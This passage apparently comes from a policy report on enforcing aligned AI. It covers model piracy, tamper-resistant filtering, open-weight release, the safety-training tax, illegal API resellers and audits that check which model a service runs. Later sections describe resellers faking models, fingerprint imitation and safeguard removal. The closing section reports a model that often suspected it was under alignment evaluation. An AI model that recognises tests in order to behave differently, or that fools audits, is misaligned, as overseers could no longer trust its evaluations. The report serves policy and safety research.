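Films are also easy to copy, and economists have measured what happened when British courts tried to cut off the supply. The courts ordered six internet providers, which together served 98% of the market, to block pirate sites in three waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If the heavy users changed their habits more after a block, the block was probably the cause.

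| Action | Effect on lawful viewing or sales |
|---|---|
| Blocking The Pirate Bay, the most popular site, in 2012 | No increase |
| Blocking 19 more sites in 2013 | Use of paid streaming rose by an amount similar to 2014 |
| Blocking 53 more sites in 2014 | Use of paid streaming rose by 7–12% among affected users |
| Closing Megaupload, a site that stored pirated files, in 2012 | Digital film revenue rose by 6.5–8.5%, but cinema revenue fell on average for the films on the site |

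After the first block, users went to other pirate sites or disguised their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Danaher, Hersh and colleagues think the later blocks worked better because fewer familiar sites were left. Finding a new one took time, and an unfamiliar site might carry malware. Smith, in *Website Blocking Revisited*, estimates that piracy fell 22% among affected users and 16% among all users after the 2014 blocks. Most piracy continued, and Smith suspects that further blocks would achieve less because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay.

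In an earlier version of the British study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose that their research group receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an interest in these findings. They say the association had no control over the work.

American authorities closed Megaupload in January 2012 by seizing its servers, which removed the files themselves. The site held 25 petabytes of data and carried 4% of the world's internet traffic. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared 12 countries, using data from three major studios, and estimated that the closure raised digital film sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. Sales rose most in places like Spain, where almost 17% of internet users had visited the site or its streaming partner in the month before it closed, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. That pattern fits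 the idea that the closure pushed people towards lawful films.

In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found a less favourable result for cinemas. They compared films that had been on Megaupload with films that had not, and found that only films showing in many cinemas gained from the site's closure. Smaller films may have lost word of mouth from pirates. Closing one large site can also reduce supply elsewhere, at least for a while. Peukert and colleagues report that several rival sites closed or restricted their services for fear of prosecution, including Fileserve, which limited users to downloading files they had uploaded themselves.

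The British results suggest that blocking one popular host of AI models would do little to reduce unlawful use, but that blocking dozens at once would reduce it somewhat. If the evasion rate was 20% and blocking moved 16% of unlawful use to lawful systems, the rate would fall to about 17%. The effect might be smaller, because film pirates go back for new films every week, whereas someone who wants a model needs to find it only once. A replacement host would also be easy to set up. Megaupload's library was expensive to rebuild, but a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive.

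Businesses may be easier to deter than film pirates. The freight company answers to auditors and customers, and its manager would hesitate to connect software from an unfamiliar site to the company's bank account. Blocking such sites would probably stop some companies like this one, but not a criminal group willing to search for the software.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

If officials cannot withdraw a dangerous model, developers might at least make released models harder to turn into dangerous ones. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, and people with the weights can remove those safeguards cheaply. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found current protections against tampering insufficient. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

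*Deep Ignorance* (2025), one of the larger tests, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The study then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly the text of 2,000 books. The protection held up well under more retraining than earlier published tests had reported.

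In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. In a one-billion-parameter model, undoing this protection took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at other subjects, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

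Making it 20 times more expensive to restore the knowledge to a filtered model, say $10,000 instead of $500, would put off many people. But only one person has to pay, because, as Tse and colleagues warn, somebody who has modified a model can pass the result to any number of others. Even if a protection stopped 99 people in 100 from modifying the model, they could still get the dangerous version from the one who succeeded.

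The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small. Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters, over 100 times as many. Filtering may work better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

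Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genetic sequence model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both teams did this before anyone had tested how well filtering in such models stands up to tampering.

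Studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. It describes the field as being in a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. A regulator certifying a model as tamper-resistant today would have no settled standard to apply.

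Filtering also has limits that better tests would not remove. It can't stop a user from supplying the missing information later, and it doesn't make a model aligned. It works better for virology than for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### Should developers publish the most capable weights?

If nobody can withdraw a released model and its safeguards may not last, the surest point of control is the decision to release it. That decision was publicly disputed in July 2026, when the US government was considering action against models like Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter against restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight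 AI ban* (2026). Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that he did not want to ban the rest as a category. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He rejected the letter's argument that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. Masnick (2026) countered in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company's conditions would ban everything that makes open models good.

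Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and in August 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Closed-model companies would benefit from rules that held back cheaper competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of this.

Supporters of open release also argue that it makes AI safer. Tse and colleagues point out that some alignment research requires direct access to a model's weights, and that outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. Open weights let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let security teams adapt a model to their own defences. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need such models to resist authoritarian governments.

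Gomes argues that restriction can make matters worse by pushing users towards unsupervised channels. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey supports the claim that people ignore workplace bans, but does not show that they switched to more dangerous tools. If the Environmental Investigation Agency was right about the motive, the CFC-11 case is a closer precedent, because restrictions on one foam gas led some manufacturers back to a worse one.

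An important question for a mandate on aligned AI is whether open release increases the danger from misaligned models or only from malicious users. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does. Even if the likelihood is the same, a misaligned model is harder to withdraw after open release, because a company can switch off its own closed model but not other people's copies of an open one.

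Amodei also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. This is a strong objection to a ban aimed at deliberate misuse, but a weaker one to a mandate aimed at misalignment, because an honest freight company that runs a misaligned model can cause harm without meaning to.

Proposals for tiered release try to keep most of the benefits of openness while holding back the riskiest models. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could download small models for learning. Registered users could get more capable models for research and business, with tighter controls as capability rises. The most capable models would stay on their operators' machines, and only vetted organisations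 could use them. An independent body would judge each model on four criteria: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. It would place the model in the most restrictive tier that any of these criteria indicated.

Some people support both open models and limits on releasing them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. But Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which Seger and colleagues recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models.

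The tiers would work only if developers in other countries also followed them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can help at the right points in the supply chain, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Much therefore depends on China, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish some of the leading open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Chinese companies kept publishing after developers elsewhere had stopped, the freight company's contractor could offer it a new model every few months instead of an ageing one.

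## Is unsafe AI cheaper, and can the price difference be closed?

The contractor in the freight company example charges £6,000 a month less than the certified system costs. Safety may account for little of that difference, because anyone who copies a model also avoids the cost of developing it. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of the two prices.

| Part of the monthly price | Certified system | Contractor's system |
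|---|---|---|
| Chips, electricity and staff to run the model | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Extra cost of safety training | £500 | – |
| Certification and monitoring | £1,000 | – |
| Developer's other training costs and profit | £5,500 | – |
| Contractor's profit | – | £1,000 |
| Total | £10,000 | £4,000 |

On these figures, safety training and certification make up a quarter of the price gap. If researchers could align models at no cost, the gap would shrink by only £500.

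The cost of certification per customer depends on how many customers share it. If testing a model costs £10 million a year, a developer with 10,000 customers has to charge each of them about £83 a month to cover it, and one with 500 has to charge about £1,667. Expensive tests would hurt small developers most, and could leave the large ones with fewer competitors to hold down their prices.

Running costs are falling fast. Gomes cites Stanford University's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. If the running costs in the table fell almost to zero, the certified system would cost about £7,000 and the illegal one about £1,000. The gap would still be about £6,000, but the certified system would cost seven times as much as the illegal one instead of two and a half times.

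### How much performance does safety training cost?

The alignment tax can also be slower development or worse answers. A 2017 article by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, listed in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax*, covers the extra development time that alignment would need. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano, who discussed the tax in a 2020 talk, with distinguishing two responses: getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them, and reducing it through research.

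*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reports early results from standard tests given to models with and without a prompt designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. The prompt did not change the models' weights, so these results could not show how safety training would affect performance.

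Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much accuracy safety training takes away from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of a separate set of harmful questions. When the training examples contained only a short fixed thought and a refusal, harmful answers fell to under 1%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63% to 32%, below the 41% its parent model had scored before being trained to reason. When the examples contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

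The training itself took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax was in performance.

Later methods have done much better. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each training step, their method computes one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. For example, if moving east improves reasoning and the safety change points three steps north and two steps west, the method keeps only the three steps north.

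The table compares general test scores before and after safety training. The two studies used different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

| Study | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 32 billion parameters | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning | 32 billion | 63.4 | 56.3 | −7.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | +1.5 |
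| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | −0.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, one knowledge test only | 671 billion | 86.6 | 85.3 | −1.3 |

The small gains may be due to chance. One of the five tests behind the 14-billion model's average has only 30 questions, and the model got one more of them right after training. That one answer raised the average by two thirds of a point, which is more than the whole gain.

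Another recent method, *ReSI* (2026), gave similar results. After safety training, three of four models kept or improved their scores on a hard science test, while the fourth had a larger drop. All four got worse at following instructions by one to two percentage points. These figures come from single training runs, so they too could partly reflect luck.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of ability is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice and notes that methods for reducing it still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence does not justify assuming a loss. The newer results support the second view, at least for the abilities these tests cover.

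Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, which customers would notice but general tests can miss. Sun and colleagues also tried harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. Its safety scores match those of the 7-billion model in the table, so this is probably the model that lost only 0.7 points. Adding harmless examples to the training cut the refusals to 22% but lowered the average safety score from 99% to 96%. Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, because few of their requests look dangerous.

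These studies mainly tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so they measured the cost of safeguards more than the cost of alignment. There is still no agreed test for alignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if its alignment tax is low. The paper's method adds artificial documents to the text developers already use to train their models. It needs no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on general abilities.

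### Open models are a poor stand-in for unsafe ones

The best guide today to the price of an unsafe system is the price of an open-weight model. Open models such as Kimi K3 are much cheaper than the best closed ones and only a few months behind in capability, so buyers who accept that lag can save a lot of money.

An open model can answer risky prompts as safely as a closed one. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-235B gave safe answers 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which are both closed. Extra safety training raised the rate for DeepSeek-R1, another open model, from 94.6% to 98.8%. These models date from 2025, and giving safe answers to risky prompts is only one part of alignment.

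Competition more likely explains the price difference. Several companies can run the same open model and undercut one another, while the developer of a closed model controls who sells it. If a regulator certified a suitable open model, a hosting company might offer it to the freight company for £5,500 a month: £3,000 to run it, £500 for safety training, £1,000 for certification and monitoring, and £1,000 in profit. This would reduce the price gap from £6,000 to £1,500.

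### Illegal access to closed models

People can also get closed models cheaply by breaking the rules. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets one program send requests to another, in this case an AI model.

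Many resellers serve customers in China, where leading American developers do not allow access to their models. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Anthropic's Claude. The size of the trade is uncertain, because *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) also gives a count of just over 10,800 servers.

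According to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China Newsweek, 2026), a typical illegal reseller registers or buys large numbers of accounts with American developers, connects them to a server outside China, and sells access to the pool. One operator estimated that starting costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), since free software handles the billing and customer accounts.

Lenhard (2026) tracks 49 resellers in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a blog post for the security company Vectoral. The ten cheapest charge 94–98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Prices this low can't cover the cost of running the model, so somebody else must be paying. China Newsweek's sources describe resellers who exploit free trials and refunds, use stolen credit cards, or sell customers' conversations to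 AI companies as training data.

Customers may not get what they paid for. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers passed off weak models as better ones and that some hid malicious code in their responses. Researchers tested more than 400 of these services and found that nine (about 2%) inserted malicious code. Contaminated gas kept large industrial users away from smuggled CFCs, and a freight company that connects its bank account to an AI system has similar reasons to be cautious.

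Under a mandate, this trade might lead some buyers who wanted only to save money to use a stolen aligned model instead of an unsafe one. At 3% of the official price, access to the £10,000 certified system would cost £300, far less than the contractor's uncertified one. But the developer could not identify and cut off a reseller's customer who was planning an attack. The reseller could also secretly switch all its customers to an uncertified model.

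Resellers are easier to police than people who share weights, because they need a continuing supply of accounts. In May 2026 a reseller in Shanghai announced that police had detained him for 37 days, and at least one competitor quickly closed. Some suppliers have since started asking resellers for a business licence. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the American government already has the tools to act against the trade. If developers and police closed enough accounts, the discounts would shrink, because they depend on access that somebody else pays for.

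### The freight company's decision

The manager has to weigh more than the two prices. Suppose the company sends its AI system 20,000 requests a month, and:

- the certified system wrongly refuses 1% of them, and each refusal costs £2 of a clerk's time (£400 a month);
- the illegal system is an older model that makes mistakes on an extra 1% of requests, at £15 each (£3,000);
- the company needs a technician to look after the illegal system, because the contractor offers no support (£500);
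- inspectors have a 1% chance each month of catching the company, which would lose £100,000 in fines and lost business (£1,000 on average).

The illegal system's advantage is then:

price gap + refusals − extra mistakes − support − legal risk

= £6,000 + £400 − £3,000 − £500 − £1,000 = £1,900 a month

The company saves money by breaking the law. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cheaper system | Monthly difference |
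|---|---|---|
| None | Illegal | £1,900 |
| Safety training costs nothing | Illegal | £1,400 |
| Certified system never refuses wrongly | Illegal | £1,500 |
| Loss if caught doubles to £200,000 | Illegal | £900 |
| Chance of being caught rises to 3% a month | Certified | £100 |
| Developer cuts its price by £2,200 | Certified | £300 |
| Illegal system makes 2% more mistakes instead of 1% | Certified | £1,100 |
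| Illegal system makes no extra mistakes | Illegal | £4,900 |

The result depends heavily on how many more mistakes the illegal system makes than the legal one. Going from no extra mistakes to 2% changes the result by £6,000, as much as the whole price gap. The difference in quality also determines how much policing the government needs. With 1% extra mistakes, the law deters the company once the chance of being caught exceeds 2.9% a month, or about 30% a year. If the illegal system is just as good, that chance has to exceed 5.9% a month, or about 50% a year.

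Quality also matters more than the £500 spent on safety training. If that training caused the certified system to make one extra mistake in every hundred requests, the company would lose £3,000 a month. Refusals could matter as much for some firms. A haulier of industrial chemicals often mentions poisons and explosives in its bookings, so the system might wrongly refuse 10% of its requests, which would cost the firm £4,000.

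These sums exclude harm to strangers, but liability law can make the company pay for some of it. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability rules apply to businesses that deploy modified AI models. If the freight company expected to pay £2,000 a month on average for damage its illegal system caused to others, the certified system would be slightly cheaper.

### Substitutes and equipment bans

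Refrigerant users complied more readily once they had a workable substitute, such as HFC-134a for car air conditioners. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), chemical companies became less opposed to controls once they saw that these were inevitable, and they began researching alternatives.

Unlike a lawful refrigerant, a lawful AI model is as cheap to copy as an illegal one. A government or charity could pay once to align and certify an open-weight model, then let every business download it. If the freight company could rent such a model for £5,500, and it made as many mistakes as the illegal one, the total cost including mistakes and refusals would be £8,900 a month, against £8,500 for the illegal system. The chance of being caught would then need to exceed only 1.4% a month, half the earlier threshold.

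Publishing a model as a lawful substitute would suit routine work better than the most demanding tasks. If a model is capable enough to be dangerous once someone strips its safeguards, publishing it would also supply the black market.

A counterpart to the ban on CFC-12 in new cars is harder to find for AI, because a computer that runs certified models can also run uncertified ones. Resellers deliberately copy the standard interface that developers use, so customers can easily switch suppliers.

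Regulators could instead target the services that businesses need their AI systems to use. A bank, for example, might accept automated payment instructions only from software with a valid certificate. A contractor supplying an unsafe system would then have to forge or borrow a certificate for every customer, and the break-even formula for smugglers suggests that such recurring costs deter more than occasional fines. The rule would not affect a model that only writes text or code, and it might miss a system that uses the bank's website as a clerk would.

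Governments can also build demand for the lawful product through their own purchasing. Some changed their contracts to restrict the purchase of ozone-depleting substances, and they could similarly require every firm that wants public work to use certified AI. A freight company that moves hospital supplies would then risk losing its largest customer if it used uncertified AI to save £1,900 a month.

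### Who pays the difference?

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the Montreal Protocol, meaning the extra cost of the safer option. If a new production line would cost a refrigerator factory $1 million with the old gas and $1.4 million with its replacement, the Fund might pay the $400,000 difference. Its projects have averaged about $450,000 each. India had worried about depending on rich countries for technology, and the offer of money helped persuade both India and China to join. Donor and recipient countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups.

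The Fund's $695 million for 2027–29 consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The budget for 2024–26 was nearly $1 billion.

A similar fund for AI would face a recurring cost, because the freight company faces the price gap every month, whereas a factory converts only once. The Multilateral Fund's new budget is about $232 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that would cover a £6,000 monthly gap for only about 2,500 companies. The same money would achieve much more if it were spent on certified open models, or on testing laboratories in countries that have none.

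Governments could also subsidise access to monitored cloud services. Gomes would rather keep models open and build checks into the chips that run them, but he expects such subsidies to keep more users visible to auditors. The subsidies would not win over people who want to avoid oversight, so they would reach honest firms that cannot afford certified systems, but not criminals.

Another approach is to make unsafe development more expensive. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes tradable permits for the compute used in the largest training runs. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. For example, if permits cost £1 million each, a safe developer might need 80 for a run for which a riskier competitor would need 120. The £40 million saved could more than cover the safe developer's alignment tax.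 Auctioning the permits would raise money for audits in poorer countries.

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold. The permits would also not affect the contractor, who copies a finished model and needs no large training run.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying outside costly. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as other countries joined. The Stimson Center calls the threat of restrictions a significant incentive to join. It cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances at the time, so most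 countries depended on foreign manufacturers.

The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. An inspector can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar trade measures for AI. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify the countries and other jurisdictions that met them, rather than individual companies or models. Certified jurisdictions could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal draws on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and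 measures against money laundering.

The proposal's main attraction is that the organisation would have to assess fewer than 200 governments instead of millions of users. Each government would have a commercial reason to police its own companies, since all its exporters could lose access to foreign markets if one regulator were lax.

The import ban has the same weakness as the one the ozone treaty's members abandoned. A machine part would carry no trace of an uncertified AI system that designed it or planned its delivery, so customs officers would have to rely on documents, as they did with "recycled" CFCs. Export controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical goods and few companies make the best ones.

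Certifiers also check whether a government has adequate rules and oversight. These can fail for years without anyone noticing, as they did when Chinese factories secretly made CFC-11. An organisation that certified jurisdictions would need its own way of finding such failures, and would have to be willing to withdraw a powerful member's certificate.

The strength of the threat of exclusion depends on which countries join. If the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, both joined, other countries would find it very hard to stay out. If only one did, countries could turn to the other for chips and models, and the restrictions might split the world into two markets without making either safer. Gomes expects restrictions without lawful alternatives to push users towards providers outside Western regulation, a particular danger for poorer countries that could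 not afford to meet the standards.

Even a nearly universal agreement would not stop downloads of open-weight models. A country that lost its supply of CFCs had to build a chemical plant or go without, while a country excluded from trade in AI could keep using every open-weight model it had already copied. It would lose access to newer chips and certified services, so the penalty would grow as its models and machines became outdated.

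## Can an inspector tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one?

A customs officer with a portable analyser can identify the gas in a cylinder, even if the cylinder is mislabelled, and knowing which gas it is is enough to know how harmful it is. An inspector at the freight company would have to find out separately which model is running and whether it is aligned. Researchers can often identify the model, but there is no accepted test for alignment.

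### Which model is running?

The method depends on how much access the inspector has.

| Method | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing the file with the certified one | The weights on the company's machine |
| Comparing replies with those of a reference model | Permission to send requests to both |
| Scoring replies with the certified model | Permission to send requests, and a copy of the certified model's weights |
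| Looking for a hidden mark | A developer who added the mark before release |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Cooperation from whoever runs the model, and often special chips |

An inspector with access to the weights can compute a short code from the file, called a hash, and compare it with the certified model's hash. If they match, the file is almost certainly the certified model. But a match doesn't prove that this file is the one handling the company's requests, and a mismatch may reflect a change to only a single number in the weights. When the model runs on somebody else's machines, the inspector can usually only send it questions and study the replies.

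*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models by asking them to pick a number or a colour at random. Each model gives some answers far more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. In an invented example, the certified model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries, while the freight company's system picks it in 15 of 50. If the company were running the certified model, its system should have picked 7 about 30 times, and a standard statistical test puts the chance of so large a gap at less than one in 30,000.

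Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results. They tested every pairing of 16 models. For the four models they calculated costs for, the audit gave the right answer more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five US cents. These accuracy figures barely reflect false alarms, because each is an average over 16 services, only one of which was honest. They would stay above 99.5% even if the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest services, the researchers' target rate.

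Harmless changes in settings cause many more false alarms. When Miao and colleagues kept the same DeepSeek model but told it, for example, to answer in lowercase, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. The freight company would certainly give its system instructions, so the inspector would have to give the reference model the same ones.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method meant to allow for differences in settings. The auditor uses the certified model's weights to calculate how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. A change of settings shifts all the scores together, and the method corrects for that shift. If a different model wrote the replies, some still look improbable after the correction.

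With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also simulated a supplier that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model. The method caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but never caught it in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. This is a serious gap for a mandate, since a regulator might have withdrawn that previous release.

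Tolerating more honest variation makes cheats harder to catch. *API-TAIL* also covers an earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). After TokenRhythm recalibrated that method to accept the same range of honest settings, it could no longer detect a 10% substitution at all. TokenRhythm was testing a competitor, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. None of these methods yet meets all four requirements that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists for a good audit: few false alarms, few misses, resistance to countermeasures, and the ability to work across different models and levels of access.

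### Marks and proofs

A developer can make a model easier to identify by adding a mark in advance, such as an odd answer that only the marked model gives to a secret question, or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. Neither helps with models that developers released without one. Tse and colleagues also warn that people who have the weights can remove or get around labelling built into them. A mark would therefore be more useful for recognising certified models than for catching illegal ones, whose suppliers have good reason to leave it out. Even for certified models, a mark should not be the only evidence. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

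Stronger proof has to come from the machine that runs the model. Some chips have a sealed area (a trusted execution environment) that can certify which software is running inside it. Other methods use a secret task to check the model's internal calculations. Wu and colleagues note that all of these methods need access to more than the final text, and that none by itself stops a middleman from altering the reply on its way to the customer. To prevent that, the supplier also has to sign each reply cryptographically.

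A contractor selling an illegal model would not volunteer for any of this. But a law could make proof a condition of sale, as Germany did when it required every seller of HFCs to document the quota that covered them. The inspector would then only have to show that the contractor had no valid proof, not work out which model it had installed.

### What auditors found at resellers

Researchers have tried some of these methods on real resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. For instance, the "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers looked like a small open-weight model.

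To measure the method's errors, Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three of them honest. Fingerprinting, which matches replies to a library of known models, wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A second test, which statistically compares the replies with official ones, wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If all 24 of the resellers' services had been honest, fingerprinting would have flagged fewer than one on average. Most of the 11 mismatches are therefore probably real, although six test services are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

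A service can match a model's fingerprint and still behave differently from the official version. At all three resellers, the service sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model's fingerprint, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by what they know and don't know, fingerprints the whole service, including any hidden instructions, rather than the weights alone.

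Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They found significant differences from the official models at seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. They had not chosen the resellers at random, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had switched between showing a significant difference and not showing one. The result of a single inspection might therefore depend on when it takes place.

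In the first round, four resellers also returned commands for other software to carry out, although the researchers had forbidden such commands. The researchers did not run them. This problem would worry the freight company more than a substitute model, because in a system connected to a bank account, such a command could be a payment.

### Why there is no accepted test of alignment

Even if the inspector proves that the freight company runs the certified model, that model may still be unsafe. Certification relies on testing whether a model reliably acts as intended, which is hard to do.

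People disagree about whose intentions should count. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note that developers mostly train models to follow the company's own policies or to satisfy individual users. They propose using law as a minimum standard, so that an aligned system would, for example, refuse to make fraudulent claims when selling a product. This would give a certifier something more definite to test, but someone would still have to choose which country's law applied and how much certainty to demand.

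Reliability is hard to test because serious failures can be rare. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A certifier would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The freight company, at 20,000 requests a month, would encounter the failure about twice a month.

No one knows how often an alignment test is wrong. Zhang and colleagues could measure the errors of their fingerprinting because they knew which model was behind each of their six services. Measuring the errors of an alignment test would require models already known to be aligned or misaligned, and there is no independent way to tell which they are. Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but a test that catches that model may miss problems that arise by accident.

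### When a model suspects a test

A chemical analyser works because a gas can't react to being inspected, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states that alignment is not solved. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

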